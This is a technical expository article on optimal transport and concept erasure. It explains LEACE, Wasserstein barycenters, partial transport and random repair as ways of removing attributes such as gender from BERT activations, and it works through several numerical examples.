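# Optimal transport and the smallest edit that erases a concept from a model's activations

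## Concepts in activations, linear erasure and transport distance

Concept erasure methods edit the numbers inside a neural network so that a classifier can no longer recover a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, from them. Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. Galichon and Henry (2026), in *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport*, trace it to the French engineer Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move piles of dirt most efficiently, and to the Russian mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who formulated the problem probabilistically around 1940. Hiding a concept from every possible classifier requires making several distributions identical, so finding the smallest edit that does this is an optimal transport problem.

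Removing gender or race can keep a classifier from using them, a fairness motive that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) give in *LEACE*. Removing a medical detail protects privacy when hospitals share numbers computed from patients' images, the case that He, Li and colleagues (2026) study in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Researchers also erase a concept to learn whether a model uses it. For example, a model that relied on parts of speech should predict words worse without them.

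The running example is Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies, each labeled with a gender and a profession. For each biography, the language model BERT computes a vector of several hundred numbers at each of its layers, called an activation and written X. The concept label Z is gender, which takes two values in this dataset. The share of biographies in class z is p_z, and the class-conditional distribution μ_z is the distribution of activations among the biographies in that class. A probe is a classifier trained to predict Z from X. The aim is to replace X with an edited activation X' that hides gender from the probe but still lets a second classifier predict the profession. Leakage is how much better a probe trained on X' does on held-out data than a constant guess, which ignores the activation and uses only the class shares.

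Erasure can be judged by two standards. Full erasure requires X' to be statistically independent of Z, so that the edited activations of women and men follow the same distribution. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) start from this standard, stated as zero mutual information between activation and label, then relax it because they are interested in linear probes. The weaker standard, linear guardedness, requires only that no linear probe predict the concept better than a constant guess.

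### Equal means and LEACE

A concept is linearly guarded when no linear classifier can predict it with a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, where the loss is convex, such as the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises. This holds exactly when all classes have the same mean activation.

If every class has the same mean m, no linear probe can beat the best constant guess. A linear probe outputs scores AX + b, which average Am + b in every class. By Jensen's inequality, the probe's average loss within each class is at least the loss at that average score, so a probe that ignores X and always outputs Am + b does at least as well. The converse can be shown with cross-entropy loss. At the best constant guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for class z is p_z(E[X] − E[X | Z = z]). If some class mean differs from the overall mean, this gradient is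 not zero, and a small step against it gives a linear probe that beats the constant.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, enforces equal means at the lowest price. Among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that equalise the class means, it picks the one with the smallest edit cost E‖X' − X‖², the mean squared distance between original and edited activations. The solution has a closed form. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of X, and let W be the inverse square root of Σ, or its pseudoinverse if Σ is singular. Then

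X' = X − W⁺PW(X − E[X]),

where W⁺ undoes W and P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the class means differ after multiplication by W. Read from right to left, the formula centres the activation, whitens it (rescales it so that every direction has variance one and no two directions correlate), isolates the part that carries the mean difference, converts that part back to the original units and subtracts it.

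With two classes and an invertible Σ, the formula shrinks further. Write δ for the difference between the class means. Then

X' = X − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(X − E[X])] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

so every activation slides along the line that joins the two means. The fraction averages to exactly one unit more in one class than in the other, and the subtraction therefore cancels δ. The edit cost is ‖δ‖² / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

A more obvious method would delete only the component of X along δ. That also equalises the means, but it usually moves the activations further. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and δ = (1, 1). Deleting the component along δ moves them a mean squared distance of 2.5, compared with 1.6 for LEACE. LEACE does better because the size of each edit depends mostly on the lower-variance coordinate, where the same mean difference is larger relative to the spread. The projection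 along δ is common in activation steering, the practice of changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction while the model runs. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that this projection is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero and the identity matrix as covariance.

On the BERT biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that erasing gender lowered the accuracy of a profession classifier only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in the true positive rate, the rate at which the classifier recognises people who do hold a given profession, fell by more than half, from 0.198 to 0.084. The theorem doesn't imply that this gap should close completely, because LEACE equalises the means over all biographies, while the true positive rate compares women and men within one profession. LEACE also computes its means and covariances from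 a finite sample, and He and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only that sample. A linear probe fitted to the same data will fail by construction, so its failure is not evidence about new inputs.

### What equal means leave readable

Suppose the activation is a single number, and the data has equally many women and men. The number is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 among women and 3 among men. Because the means are equal, LEACE changes nothing. Yet a large value, positive or negative, probably belongs to a man. A probe that guesses "man" whenever the absolute value exceeds 1.57 is right for 88% of the women and 60% of the men, or 74% overall.

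Even a single cutoff does better than chance here, since guessing "man" above +1.57 and "woman" below it is right 62% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem, because the share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss. Logistic regression fitted to these activations would give a constant output and miss the cutoff, but a direct search would find it. Ravfogel and colleagues define a separate version of guardedness based on accuracy, because a probe can have perfect accuracy and still have a high loss. In their example, the probe always gives the correct label a probability barely above one half, so its loss is almost as high as that of a coin flip.

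They also found a weakness closer to ordinary practice. Suppose activations form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with women in two opposite quadrants and men in the other two. Both class means sit at the centre, but a linear classifier with four output classes can still identify the quadrant, and therefore the gender, by picking the highest of four linear scores. To test this on the BERT biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues first applied an earlier linear eraser, after which linear probes beat the majority guess by at most two percentage points. They then trained multiclass classifiers on the edited activations to reveal gender, and those with 4 to 8 output classes recovered it perfectly. This is a worst case, because the classifiers were trained for that purpose. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions revealed much less.

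How much could the best probe of any kind read? For two classes the answer is exact, and it depends on the total variation distance. This is the largest difference, over all regions A of activation space, between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to A:

TV(μ₀, μ₁) = max over A of |μ₁(A) − μ₀(A)|.

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. Any probe amounts to a choice of region: it guesses class 1 inside A and class 0 outside. With balanced classes its accuracy is

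½μ₁(A) + ½(1 − μ₀(A)) = ½ + ½(μ₁(A) − μ₀(A)),

and the best choice of A brings this to ½ + ½TV. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, prove the equivalent statement for the lowest achievable error. If the classes differ in size, the formula still holds for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. In the example with unequal spreads the total variation distance is 0.48, so the 74% probe is already the best there is. The ceiling drops to 50% only when the distance is zero, and then the two distributions are equal and the erasure is full.

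### Couplings, maps and the W2 distance

Total variation measures how well a probe can tell two groups of activations apart, but it is a poor guide to how large an edit must be to erase the difference. Suppose every woman's activation were 0 and every man's 0.001. The total variation distance would be 1 and a probe could classify every activation correctly, yet moving each activation by 0.0005 would erase the concept. As Peyré and Cuturi (2018) note in *Computational Optimal Transport*, total variation counts every move equally, however short. A measure of edit size needs to grow with the distance each activation moves.

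The basic object for this is a coupling. A coupling of two distributions μ and ν is a pair of random vectors (X, Y) with a joint distribution, such that X follows μ and Y follows ν. It describes one way of rearranging μ into ν, by stating how much of the mass at each starting point goes to each destination. Galichon and Henry call a coupling deterministic when a function T fixes the destination, Y = T(X). Such a T, which moves one distribution onto another, is a transport map. The 2-Wasserstein distance, or W2 distance, takes the cheapest coupling under squared distance:

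W2(μ, ν)² = min over couplings of E‖X − Y‖².

(Kantorovich was the one who used transport to define a distance between distributions. The name Wasserstein stuck through misattribution.)

An optimal coupling exists under very mild conditions, but a transport map may not. If all of μ sits at one point, no function can spread it into a bell curve, as Quirke and Belrose (2025) remark in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. A coupling can, because it may split the mass at a point among many destinations. By Brenier's theorem, if μ has a density and both distributions have finite variance, the optimal coupling is unique and comes from a map that is the gradient of a convex function. Recorded activations are a finite set of points without a density, so when the samples differ in size, the mass at some points will generally have to be split.

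In one dimension, the optimal coupling matches equal quantiles. The lowest tenth of μ goes to the lowest tenth of ν, the median goes to the median, and so on. If F and G are the cumulative distribution functions of μ and ν, the map is T(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)). Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, requires μ to have no atoms, meaning that no single value has positive probability.

For samples of equal size, the rule is to sort both and pair them in order. Take activations 1, 2 and 6 in one class and 3, 5 and 7 in the other. Sorted pairing moves them by 2, 3 and 1, for a mean squared displacement of 14/3, or about 4.7. If the first two cross, so that 1 goes to 5 and 2 goes to 3, the mean rises to 6. Crossing never reduces the total squared displacement, because for x < x' and y < y', swapping the destinations y and y' adds 2(x' − x)(y' − y) to it.

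Normal distributions make the rule explicit. The quantile of a normal distribution at level t is m + s·q(t), where m is its mean, s its standard deviation and q(t) the standard normal quantile. Subtracting one such expression from another, squaring and averaging over t gives

W2² = (m₀ − m₁)² + (s₀ − s₁)².

Peyré and Cuturi interpret this geometrically. If we plot each normal distribution as the point (m, s) in the plane, W2 is the straight-line distance between the points. The optimal map is T(x) = m₁ + (s₁/s₀)(x − m₀), which shifts the mean and rescales the spread.

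### The barycenter

Full erasure must map every class to the same distribution. Under certain conditions, the smallest edit that does this maps every class to the barycenter, the distribution ν that minimises the weighted sum Σ p_z W2(μ_z, ν)². Quirke and Belrose frame erasure as a search for a barycenter and one map T_z per class. An eraser built from these maps is label-aware because it needs each input's label to select T_z, whereas LEACE is label-free and applies the same map to every input.

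In one dimension the barycenter's quantile at each level is the weighted average of the class quantiles at that level. It averages positions, and so differs from the pooled distribution of all activations, which averages densities. For two normal distributions the averaged quantile is

(p₀m₀ + p₁m₁) + (p₀s₀ + p₁s₁)·q(t),

which belongs to another normal distribution. Its mean is the average of the means, and its standard deviation is the average of the standard deviations, not the square root of the averaged variances.

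When the women's and men's activations both have mean 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, their barycenter has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The map for women doubles each activation, and the map for men multiplies it by two thirds. Each class moves a W2 distance of 1, so the mean squared displacement over all inputs is 1, and the accuracy of the best possible probe falls from 74% to 50%. Moving only the men, onto the women's distribution, would hide gender equally well, but the mean squared displacement over all inputs would be 2, since half of the inputs would move with a mean squared displacement of 4. If the class means were −2 and 2 instead of 0, the barycenter would be the same, and moving both classes to it would give a mean squared displacement of 5, with 4 from aligning the means and 1 from aligning the spreads.

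## Why the cheapest full erasure moves every class to a barycenter

Full erasure requires the edited classes to share one distribution ν, but ν can be any distribution, even a single point. For example, replacing every activation with 0 achieves full erasure. The method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) maps each class to a common distribution through the coupling with the least entropy, which depends only on probabilities and not on how far activations move. A barycenter is needed only when we also want the edit to be as small as possible.

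### From independence to distances

Suppose the eraser sees the label. Let it also randomise if it needs to, so that it may send the same activation to different places with fixed probabilities. Its edit cost is an average over the classes:

E‖X' − X‖² = Σ p_z E[‖X' − X‖² | Z = z].

Fix the target ν for the moment. Within class z, X follows μ_z and X' follows ν, so the pair (X, X') is a coupling of μ_z and ν, and its mean squared displacement is at least W2(μ_z, ν)². The eraser can reach this bound in every class at once, because it knows the label and can use a different optimal coupling for each class. The least cost of reaching ν is therefore

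Σ p_z W2(μ_z, ν)².

Only ν is left to choose. The distribution that minimises this sum is, by definition, the barycenter ν*. The smallest mean squared edit that achieves full erasure is therefore Σ p_z W2(μ_z, ν*)².

Quirke and Belrose stated this link for concept erasure in February 2025, but the corresponding result for fair prediction is older. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, proved it for numerical predictions under demographic parity, the requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every protected group. Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, extended it to predictions with any number of coordinates. Their proof follows the steps above with a prediction in place of the activation. They look for the function of X and Z closest to an outcome Y that is independent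 of Z. If Y is the activation X itself, their problem becomes full erasure with the smallest edit.

According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), Singh and colleagues matched the means and variances of classes for activation steering in 2024, using a formula that minimises the Wasserstein distance when the classes are Gaussian.

Statisticians reached the same problem while trying to remove nuisance effects from data, such as differences between laboratory batches. In *The Monge optimal transport barycenter problem*, Lipnick, Tabak and colleagues (2025) look for the map T(x, z) with the lowest transport cost whose output is independent of z. This formulation contains no barycenter, but they prove that it has the same solution as the barycenter problem whenever the optimal couplings come from maps. They also allow z to vary continuously, like age or temperature, in which case an average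 over all values of z replaces the sum over classes. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) traces this map-based formulation to work by Tabak and colleagues in 2021.

### The cost for two classes

With two classes, the minimum has a simple formula. Write D for W2(μ₀, μ₁), and let a and b be the W2 distances from the two classes to some target ν. By the triangle inequality, a + b is at least D. The smallest value of p₀a² + p₁b² under that constraint occurs at a = p₁D and b = p₀D, which gives

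least cost of full erasure = p₀p₁ W2(μ₀, μ₁)².

We can reach this value by taking an optimal coupling (X₀, X₁) of the two classes and sending both members of each pair to their weighted average, p₀X₀ + p₁X₁. The first member moves by p₁(X₁ − X₀), with mean square p₁²D², and the second moves by p₀(X₀ − X₁), with mean square p₀²D². Weighted by the class shares, these add up to p₀p₁D². Agueh and Carlier (2010), in *Barycenters in the Wasserstein space*, identify the resulting distribution with McCann's interpolation, in which every point of one distribution moves the same fraction of the way along a straight line to its partner in the other.

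Xu and Strohmer give an example in which one group has the values 1 and 4 and the other has 2 and 3. The optimal coupling pairs 1 with 2 and 4 with 3, and each value moves to the average of its pair, 1.5 or 3.5. Every value moves by 0.5, so the mean squared change is 0.25. Each value keeps its rank within its group.

The larger class moves less. If 90% of the biographies describe men, the men's activations move a tenth of the distance and the women's move nine tenths. The mean squared distance moved is 0.09D², compared with 0.10D² for moving only the women's activations. Moving both classes reduces this figure only slightly when one class is rare. The reduction is largest, at half, when the classes have equal shares.

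In another example, women and men are equally common, and their one-dimensional activations follow N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), where the second number is the variance. The W2 distance is 2, so the smallest mean squared edit that fully erases gender is ¼ · 4 = 1. The barycenter is N(0, 1), and the eraser reaches it by adding 1 to every woman's activation and subtracting 1 from every man's. The earlier pair, with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 3, also has a W2 distance of 2, so full erasure requires the same mean squared edit, although the best probe is right 84% of the time on this pair and 74% on the earlier one. The table compares the mean squared edits of several erasers.

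| Eraser | N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) | N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes to the barycenter | 1 | 1 |
| One class onto the other | 2 | 2 |
| Every activation to 0 | 2 | 5 |
| LEACE | 2 | 0 (not full erasure) |

In one dimension, as in the first three rows, the average squared W2 distance from the classes to any target ν equals the minimum plus W2(ν*, ν)², where ν* is the barycenter. Squared distances from an ordinary average obey the same identity, and it carries over because the barycenter averages the class quantiles. For the right-hand pair, the barycenter N(0, 4) lies a distance of 2 from the constant 0, so choosing 0 as the target adds 4 to the minimum of 1. In higher dimensions, the increase is at most W2(ν*, ν)² and can be somewhat smaller.

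For a constant target the rule is exact in every dimension. If the constant is the overall mean, it reads

total variance of X = least cost of full erasure + variance of the barycenter.

Mapping every activation to a constant therefore has the same transport cost as moving each class to the barycenter only if the barycenter is a single point. Lipnick and colleagues describe this as the extreme case in which the label explains all the variability in the data. At the other extreme, the classes already coincide, so the transport cost is zero because nothing moves.

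LEACE again leaves the pair with different spreads untouched. On the shifted pair, the mean difference lies along the only dimension there is, so LEACE removes that dimension and outputs 0 for everyone. This makes the mean squared edit twice as large as moving both classes to the barycenter, even though LEACE only equalizes the means. The edit is larger because LEACE doesn't use the gender label, so it must give a woman and a man with the same activation the same output. An eraser that uses the label can shift each class by 1 instead.

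### Three or more classes

The picture of matched points carries over to any number of classes. Imagine forming groups with one activation from each class, and replacing every member of a group with the group's weighted average. Agueh and Carlier prove, for classes with densities, that the barycenter comes from the matching that keeps the groups as tight as possible. Its cost is the minimum, over all joint matchings of the classes, of

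Σ p_z p_z' E‖X_z − X_z'‖²,

where the sum runs over pairs of classes and X_z is the group's member from class z.

Applying the two-class formula to each pair of classes and adding the results gives the right answer in one dimension, because sorting every class matches all the pairs optimally at once. In higher dimensions the sum is only a lower bound, because the best matches for separate pairs may be incompatible.

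Such a conflict arises when three equally common classes lie on a circle of radius 1, each split evenly between two opposite points. Class A has its points at 0° and 180°, class B at 60° and 240°, and class C at 120° and 300°. Any two classes can match points that are 60° apart, at a distance of 1, so the weighted sum of squared distances over the three pairs is 3 · (1/9) · 1 = 1/3. But these matches link 0° to 60°, 60° to 120°, and 120° to 180°, which is class A's other point, so no grouping can respect all three. The best grouping puts 0°, 60° and 120° together and the opposite points together, which gives a mean squared edit of 5/9. A concept with many values, such as profession, therefore needs a joint calculation, and the W2 distances between pairs of professions may understate the size of the edit.

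### When another target is cheaper

Moving every class to the barycenter is the smallest edit if the eraser sees the label, edit size is measured by mean squared Euclidean distance, and X' must be exactly independent of Z. Dropping any of these conditions can change the best target.

The derivation used a separate coupling for each class, which an eraser cannot do if its only input is the activation. The smallest edit with which such an eraser can fully erase the concept is at least as large as the label-aware minimum, and its best common distribution may not be the barycenter. One of Quirke and Belrose's methods works without the label by applying a single affine map to all inputs, but it leaves some of the information in place.

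If some dependence on the label is acceptable, the class distributions don't have to coincide. Xu and Strohmer measure the remaining disparity by the average pairwise W2 distance between classes, and show that the best compromise moves each class only part of the way toward the barycenter.

The barycenter splits the distance between the classes because squaring the distance penalises long moves disproportionately. With another cost function, the first steps of the derivation still hold, and the best target is the distribution that can be reached at the lowest cost under that function. Suppose the edit cost were the mean distance moved rather than the mean squared distance. For the shifted pair with equal shares, moving both classes by 1 would give a mean of 1, and so would moving only the women by 2, so moving both classes to the midpoint would have no advantage. With unequal shares, leaving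 the larger class alone and moving the smaller one all the way would give the smallest mean.

Distance may also be the wrong thing to minimise. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) requires the edited activation to be independent of the concept and the original activation to be reconstructible. In *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, Xu and Strohmer (2025) measure how much the edited activation and the label together reveal about some other variable. The barycenter is still optimal by that measure, but so are many other distributions that all classes could be moved to.

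### Existence, uniqueness and randomized maps

A barycenter exists whenever every class has finite variance. Agueh and Carlier prove this by taking a sequence of targets whose transport costs approach the infimum. Their variances stay bounded, so their mass cannot drift to infinity, and a subsequence converges to a distribution that attains the infimum.

Brenier's theorem provides an ordinary function that can carry out the erasure when the starting distribution has a density. *Polar Factorization and Monotone Rearrangement of Vector-Valued Functions* (Brenier, 1991) states this condition as giving zero probability to every set of zero volume. In one dimension, the gradients of convex functions are the nondecreasing functions, so matching by rank is a special case of the theorem. Later work relaxed the density condition slightly, requiring only that a starting distribution in d dimensions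 give zero probability to every set of dimension d − 1 or less, such as a curve in the plane or a surface in space. If every class meets this condition, each class has its own transport map T_z, and the cheapest eraser needs no randomness.

The barycenter is unique if at least one class meets the condition. Agueh and Carlier derive this from a dual version of the problem, but there is a shorter argument. Suppose ν and ν' both attain the minimum. Each class could send half of its mass by its optimal coupling with ν and the other half by its optimal coupling with ν'. This would produce the half-and-half mixture of ν and ν' at the same minimal cost, so the combined plan must be optimal for every class. But in the class that meets the condition, an optimal plan comes from a map, which sends each activation to a single place. The two couplings must therefore agree for that class, so ν = ν'.

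The three classes on the circle all violate the condition, and their barycenter is not unique. The grouping described above gives two opposite points on the 60° line, each 2/3 of the way from the centre to the circle. Two other groupings are also optimal and give similar pairs of points on the 0° and 120° lines. An eraser could use any of the three pairs, as long as it uses the same pair for every class.

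Point masses create a more practical difficulty because a function cannot split them. Suppose every woman's activation is exactly 0, while half of the men have −1 and half have 1. With equal shares of women and men, the barycenter puts half of its mass at −½ and half at ½. The men's map halves every activation. The women's single value must be split between the two points, which a randomized map can do by flipping a coin for each woman. The mean squared edit is then ¼. Without randomness, all women must land on a single point, and full erasure requires the men to land there too. The best choice is 0, which gives a mean squared edit of ½. Randomness therefore halves the mean squared edit in this example and preserves the distinction between the two groups of men, which moving everyone to 0 destroys.

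Mass on a line causes a milder problem. Suppose the women's activations are spread evenly along a vertical segment, and the men's along two parallel copies of it, at equal distances to its left and right. The optimal plan splits the mass at each point of the women's segment, sending half left and half right, which a function cannot do. A function can approximate this by sending short pieces of the segment alternately left and right, stretching each piece to fill the gaps. Shorter pieces bring the transport cost closer to the minimum, but no function reaches it.

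Real activations can contain point masses. A unit with the ReLU activation function outputs exactly 0 for every negative input, and identical texts produce identical activations. Quirke and Belrose assume that ordinary maps suffice on real datasets. Chzhen and colleagues break ties among predictions by adding random noise, with a suggested size of about 10⁻⁵, before they compare ranks. In the coin example, such noise could replace the coin, since women with negative noise would go to −½ and the others to ½.

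*Existence and Consistency of Wasserstein Barycenters* (2015) shows that as the sampled class distributions approach the true ones in W2 distance, their barycenters approach the true barycenter, provided that it is unique. This holds even though a finite sample consists entirely of point masses.

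## Transport cost as an edit budget, and what a partial edit leaves readable

Full erasure can change activations too much for their other uses. Suppose we limit the mean squared edit to a budget B that is smaller than full erasure requires. How much of the concept an eraser with access to the label can still remove depends on how we measure what remains. If the goal is a small W2 distance between two classes, the best edit moves every activation part of the way to its barycenter position. If the goal is low leakage, that edit can fail almost completely, while another edit with the same mean squared size does much better.

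### Moving part of the way

Partial transport with fraction t replaces each activation in class z with

X' = (1 − t)X + t·T_z(X).

A partial edit moves each activation a fraction t of the distance that full erasure would, so its transport cost is t² times the full cost. Two classes move toward each other along the same interpolation, and the W2 distance between them falls from D to (1 − t)D. Halving that distance therefore takes a quarter of the full transport cost.

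No other edit of two classes leaves a smaller distance at that price. Let a and b be the W2 distances that the two classes move. By the triangle inequality, the remaining distance is at least D − a − b. The budget requires p₀a² + p₁b² ≤ B, and under this constraint a + b is at most √(B/(p₀p₁)). The smallest distance that a budget B can leave is therefore

D − √(B/(p₀p₁)),

and partial transport reaches it. The overall mean of the activations also stays where it was. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, discuss both properties for a company that wants to close a wage gap over several years, without abrupt changes and without raising its total wage bill.

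Xu and Strohmer state a version for any number of classes. Let L be the square root of the edit cost, and V its value under the cheapest full erasure. Let R be the root mean squared W2 distance between two edited classes drawn at random according to the class shares. Their theorem is

V ≤ L + R/√2,

with equality only for partial transport. The best combinations of L and R then lie on a straight line. They compare this to a few points in a plane that move straight toward their average: V is the standard deviation of the points, and every step removes as much spread as it costs in movement.

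The inequality holds for two classes and in one dimension, but it can fail for three or more classes. The three classes on the circle are a counterexample. Before any edit, L is 0 and R/√2 is √(1/3), about 0.58, while V is √(5/9), about 0.75. Spreading each point into a tiny blob would supply the densities the theorem requires and barely change these numbers. The inequality fails because R uses only pairwise distances.

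A different measure of the remaining disparity avoids this. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, use the cost U of the cheapest full erasure that starts from the already edited values. Then V ≤ L + √U in every dimension, because a partial edit followed by the cheapest full erasure is itself a full erasure, and so it cannot be cheaper than the best one. If an edit may leave at most a fraction α of the original U, its cost must be at least

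(1 − √α)² times the full cost,

and partial transport with t = 1 − √α achieves this. Chzhen and Schreuder derive the rule for one-dimensional predictions, but the geometric lemma behind it covers any space in which barycenters exist.

Under this rule, the first reductions in U require much less transport than the last ones. Halving U takes 8.6% of the full transport cost, lowering it to a tenth takes 47%, and lowering it to a hundredth takes 81%, so removing the final hundredth takes the other 19%. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) extends relaxed fairness to a setting where predictions need to match only among people with the same underlying ability. For the biographies, the equivalent would be hiding gender among people in the same profession.

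The shape of the best partial edit depends on how we measure the remaining gap. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) works this out for two groups of one-dimensional values. It splits the squared transport cost into the squared change in the weighted average of the two group quantiles plus p₀p₁ times the squared change in the gap between them. Changing the average adds to the transport cost without improving fairness, so the best edit changes only the gap.

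The earlier classes have values 1, 2, 6 and 3, 5, 7, so their sorted pairs have gaps of 2, 3 and 1. A limit on the W2 distance shrinks every gap by the same factor, which is partial transport. A limit on the W1 distance, the mean gap, subtracts the same amount from each gap, stopping at zero, so a limit of 1 leaves gaps of 1, 2 and 0. A limit on the largest gap reduces only the gaps that exceed it, so a limit of 1.5 leaves gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Only the W1 limit makes one pair coincide before the others, and a probe cannot tell coinciding values apart.

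### Small distance, high leakage

If two equally common classes follow N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), full erasure has a transport cost of 1. Moving each activation a fraction t of the way shifts the class means to −(1 − t) and 1 − t, and the best probe predicts the class from the activation's sign. Its accuracy is Φ(1 − t), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Accuracy falls from 84.1% before the edit to 69.1% at a quarter of the full cost and 54.0% at 81% of it.

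If the standard deviation within each class shrinks to 0.01 and the means stay the same, the W2 distance and the transport cost of full erasure don't change, but the best accuracy becomes Φ((1 − t)/0.01). At t = 0.9 the means are still ten standard deviations from the midpoint, and a probe makes practically no errors. Lowering its accuracy to 69.1% requires t = 0.995, or 99% of the full transport cost.

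A probe's accuracy depends on the distance between classes relative to the spread within them, and W2 does not measure that ratio. If we multiplied every activation by 0.001, the W2 distance would shrink a thousandfold and no probe would lose any accuracy. Chzhen and Schreuder count this sensitivity to scale as an advantage of W2 over total variation, because a prediction rule that multiplies everyone's salary also magnifies the disparities between groups. That argument works for salaries but not for concealment, because anyone who trains a probe can rescale the activations.

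A small W2 distance restricts some probes. If a probe's score changes by at most K per unit of distance, its average scores in the two classes differ by at most K times the W2 distance. Neural networks generally have no such limit on their steepness. Chzhen and Schreuder also prove a bound on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for one-dimensional values with limited density. This distance is the largest difference between two cumulative distribution functions, and it determines how well a single cutoff can separate two classes. The bound is weak because it shrinks only with the fourth root of U, and it loosens as the peak density rises. In the example above, the peak density is about 40 for the narrow classes and 0.4 for the wide ones.

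If an edit leaves only a small distance between the classes, adding noise can limit the accuracy of every probe. After Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added in every direction, the total variation distance between the classes is at most W2/(σ√(2π)), where W2 is the distance left by the edit. For the narrow classes at t = 0.9, that distance is 0.2. Noise with σ = 0.2 lowers the best probe accuracy to about 69% and raises the total transport cost from 0.81 to 0.85. In d dimensions, however, the noise adds dσ² to the transport cost, which is a large increase for a vector of several hundred numbers.

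### Budgets that target leakage

del Barrio and colleagues ran into the same mismatch while repairing data for fair classification. They moved distributions along a Wasserstein path but judged fairness by total variation, and their bound on total variation did not improve with the fraction moved. They proposed a method called random repair. For each data point it flips a biased coin, and with probability λ it moves the point all the way to its barycenter position. Otherwise the point stays where it is.

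After random repair, class z follows the mixture (1 − λ)μ_z + λν*. The λν* term is the same for every class, so the total variation distance between two classes is exactly 1 − λ times its original value. The edit cost is λ times the full cost. Each percent of the full cost therefore removes one percent of the best probe's original advantage over chance, whatever the shape of the class distributions.

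The table compares the two methods on the wide and narrow pairs. Each entry is the accuracy of the best possible probe.

| Share of full cost | Wide classes, partial transport | Wide classes, random repair | Narrow classes, partial transport | Narrow classes, random repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1% | 84.1% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 25% | 69.1% | 75.6% | about 100% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 61.5% | 67.1% | about 100% | 75.0% |
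| 81% | 54.0% | 56.5% | about 100% | 59.5% |

Partial transport does better when the classes already overlap, because a small shift adds a lot of overlap. Random repair does better when the classes are far apart compared with their spread. In the extreme case, all of one class is at −1 and all of the other is at 1. With equal shares and a budget of 0.5, moving a random half of each class to 0 lowers the best probe's accuracy to 75%. Moving every point 71% of the way to 0 uses the same budget but leaves the classes at two separate points, so the best probe is still right 100% of the time.

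Neither method is optimal in general. To minimise leakage between two classes, an eraser should pair some points from one class with points from the other, merge each pair at its weighted average, and leave the rest unchanged. If it merges a share m of each class, the total variation distance between the classes is at most 1 − m. The transport cost of merging a pair at distance d is p₀p₁d² per unit of mass, so the eraser should use the set of pairs with the smallest total squared distance. Finding that set is also a transport problem, but one that matches only part of the mass.

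In the small samples, merging two close pairs lowers the best accuracy more than moving every value part of the way at the same transport cost. With values 1, 2, 6 and 3, 5, 7 and equal shares, full erasure has a transport cost of 7/6. Merging 2 with 3 and 6 with 7 has a transport cost of 1/6, a seventh of that. A probe can then identify the class with certainty only from the values 1 and 5, so the best accuracy falls from 100% to 67%. Partial transport with the same budget moves every value 38% of the way to its fully erased position and leaves all six distinct, so a probe can still classify them perfectly.

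Average leakage can be low even when the edit protects people very unevenly. After half of each class has moved from −1 or 1 to 0, the probe does no better than chance on the people at 0 but classifies everyone else perfectly. This may be acceptable for fairness across a population, but it is a serious flaw for privacy because half of the people have no protection.

*LEACE* and other label-free erasers cannot choose pairs by class in this way. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) bounds the total variation distance that remains after a repair map that does not use each person's group. The bound depends on a vector of tolerances that relaxes the requirement of equal distributions. Setting all the tolerances to zero gives total repair.

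### A cap on every displacement

A mean squared budget lets an eraser move a few activations very far. We might instead require that no activation move more than a distance β, for example to limit the damage to any single input. The W∞ distance between two distributions is the smallest cap on individual displacements that still allows one to be moved onto the other. For two classes with activation distributions μ₀ and μ₁, full erasure is possible exactly when W∞(μ₀, μ₁) is at most 2β, since matched points can then meet halfway. Unlike under the mean squared budget, the share of the data in each class doesn't matter.

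The two pairs of normal distributions that shared a W2 distance of 2 need very different caps. For N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), every matched pair is 2 apart, so a cap of 1 is enough to move each point halfway. For N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), the gap between matched quantiles grows without limit in the tails, so no finite cap allows full erasure, even though the mean squared cost is only 1.

If the cap is too small for full erasure, a result from research on adversarial attacks gives the exact accuracy that remains. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, study an attacker who may move each input by at most β to make a classifier fail. For two equally common classes, the best accuracy any classifier can achieve is

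½ + ½ · min over couplings of P(‖X₀ − X₁‖ > 2β).

This is a transport problem in which a pair has cost 1 if its members are more than 2β apart and cost 0 otherwise. The members of a close pair are indistinguishable because the attacker can move both to the same point.

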